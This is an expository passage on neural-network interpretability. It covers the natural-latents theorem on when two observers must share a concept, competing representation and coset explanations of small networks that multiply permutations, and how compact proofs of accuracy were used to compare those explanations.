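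Developers could instead train networks to have fewer rival explanations. Simple changes to training had mixed results in small XOR networks. A more direct method is to choose an algorithm before training. Sun and Toneva penalised a network during training when its response to interchange interventions differed from the algorithm's. They also describe Friedman and colleagues' method, which restricts training to weights that correspond to a readable program.

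Both methods make it more likely that a good explanation exists, but neither guarantees that it is the only one. For example, a network that responds correctly to the interventions used in training could respond differently to others. The first method also requires knowing a suitable algorithm in advance, and nobody knows one for most of what language models can do.

### When two observers must share a concept

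In one situation, two observers provably must share a concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the world but may use completely different concepts. They ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

Let X1 and X2 be two things that both observers can see. Each observer explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, called a latent. The theorem uses three conditions:

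- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2.
- Mediation: for each observer, X1 and X2 are independent once we know the value of that observer's latent.
- Redundancy: we can work out Alice's latent from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Given the first two conditions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob uses if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

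Suppose X1 and X2 are photographs of two parts of a bicycle. Each shows the colour of the frame and scratches unrelated to those in the other. Alice's latent is the colour, which is a natural latent. Bob's might be the colour together with the scratches in the first photograph. His latent contains more than he needs, but it still determines the colour.

By mediation, Bob's latent must contain all the information that X1 and X2 share. By redundancy, Alice's latent contains only such shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. X1 and X2 each satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1 and also of X2, which is redundancy. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in their labels.

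Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and note which side came up more often in each. We can nearly always predict one batch's result from the other's, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict a batch's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

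Natural latents are therefore unique, but they don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either one alone. For example, two switches that are each on half the time and match 90% of the time have no exact natural latent, because neither switch's state determines the other's, yet they aren't independent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many useful concepts, such as the temperature of a gas, to be approximate natural latents. We can estimate a gas's temperature from any reasonably large part of it.

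The theorem gives realists a case in which agreement about predictions leads to agreement about concepts. But it doesn't cover how a network combines its concepts to produce an answer. Two research groups could agree about a network's outputs and activations and still describe its algorithm differently.

### Three explanations of networks that multiply permutations

This happened with some small networks that multiply permutations. A permutation is a reordering of a list, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply. Given permutations x and y, the network scores each possible answer z:

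score(z) = b(z) + sum over hidden units i of uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b, u, l and r are numbers the network learns in training.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks through representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each permutation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to multiplying permutations. In their account, the network converts x and y into matrices, uses the hidden units to multiply them, and then multiplies the result by the matrix that reverses z. If z is the right answer, the final matrix changes nothing, and the sum of the numbers on its diagonal is as large as possible. The network can use this sum to identify the right answer.

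Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but "came to different conclusions". They explained the networks through cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of permutations that all move a given item to a given position.

For example, one unit helps check whether the product moves item 1 to position 5. Suppose we apply y first. If y moves item 1 to position j, then x has to move whatever is in position j to position 5. The unit assigns x one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depending on which position x moves to position 5. It assigns y the negative of the value for the position where y moves item 1. The two values cancel exactly when the product moves item 1 to position 5. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so an output of zero is ambiguous, but a positive output means the product doesn't move item 1 to position 5.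 The network can identify any permutation by combining units for all 25 pairs of item and position.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the same units. The number a unit assigns to a permutation g has the form

a · ρ(g)b

where ρ(g) is the matrix for g, a is a fixed vector, and b belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the most common case, this set has five vectors. The matrices can move b to only five places, so the unit takes at most five values and is constant on each coset. The expression is also a linear function of the matrix, which is the property that Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that numbers have both properties exactly when they have this form.

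They also explained how the units work together, which neither earlier account had fully done. For each set of vectors, the network has at least one unit for every pair of vectors in the set, and all these units use the same a. This gives the network a symmetry, so if an ideal version gets one pair of permutations right, it must get all 14,400 pairs right.

The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so the first needs only 25 units while the second needs 100.

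### What the compact proofs decided

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning each into a compact proof, which is a guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than testing every input. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and has to return a number that is never higher than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. It works in four steps:

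1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, calculate how far the right answer's score is above the next best in the ideal network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Anything the explanation leaves out raises the limit in step 3, because the program has to use the worst case for it. The method therefore favors explanations that account for every important component, and ones that reveal shortcuts, such as the symmetry that lets the program check the ideal network with a single run.

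Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |
| Unified explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Unified explanation, the 55% of networks it fits | 91.7% | not given |

The unified explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. This is strong evidence that it captures what matters in those networks, because a false or incomplete explanation would be unlikely to give such a high guarantee with so little computation. The 91.7% figure is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues identified many of the exceptions by inspecting networks with poor guarantees. In some exceptions the vector a varied between units, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. Networks in which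 a varied also tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, so training had probably found a worse solution.

The proofs did not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues warn that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because they had to decide how to turn an informal account into a program, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They are also cautious about the interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that couldn't work as the explanation describes, the effects were in the same direction.

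A compact proof also can't show that an explanation is the only one. It certifies the network's accuracy on real inputs, so two explanations that differ only in states no input produces could lead to equally good proofs. For example, a proof based on either "A and not B" or "A and B differ" would guarantee that the XOR network is always right.

The group networks support the realists in one respect, because two apparently rival explanations turned out to be incomplete descriptions of the same units. But the fuller explanation fitted only 55 of the 100 networks, while all 100 had both of the properties that earlier researchers found. Both partial descriptions are therefore still true of the other 45, and Wu and colleagues had no complete explanation to replace them.
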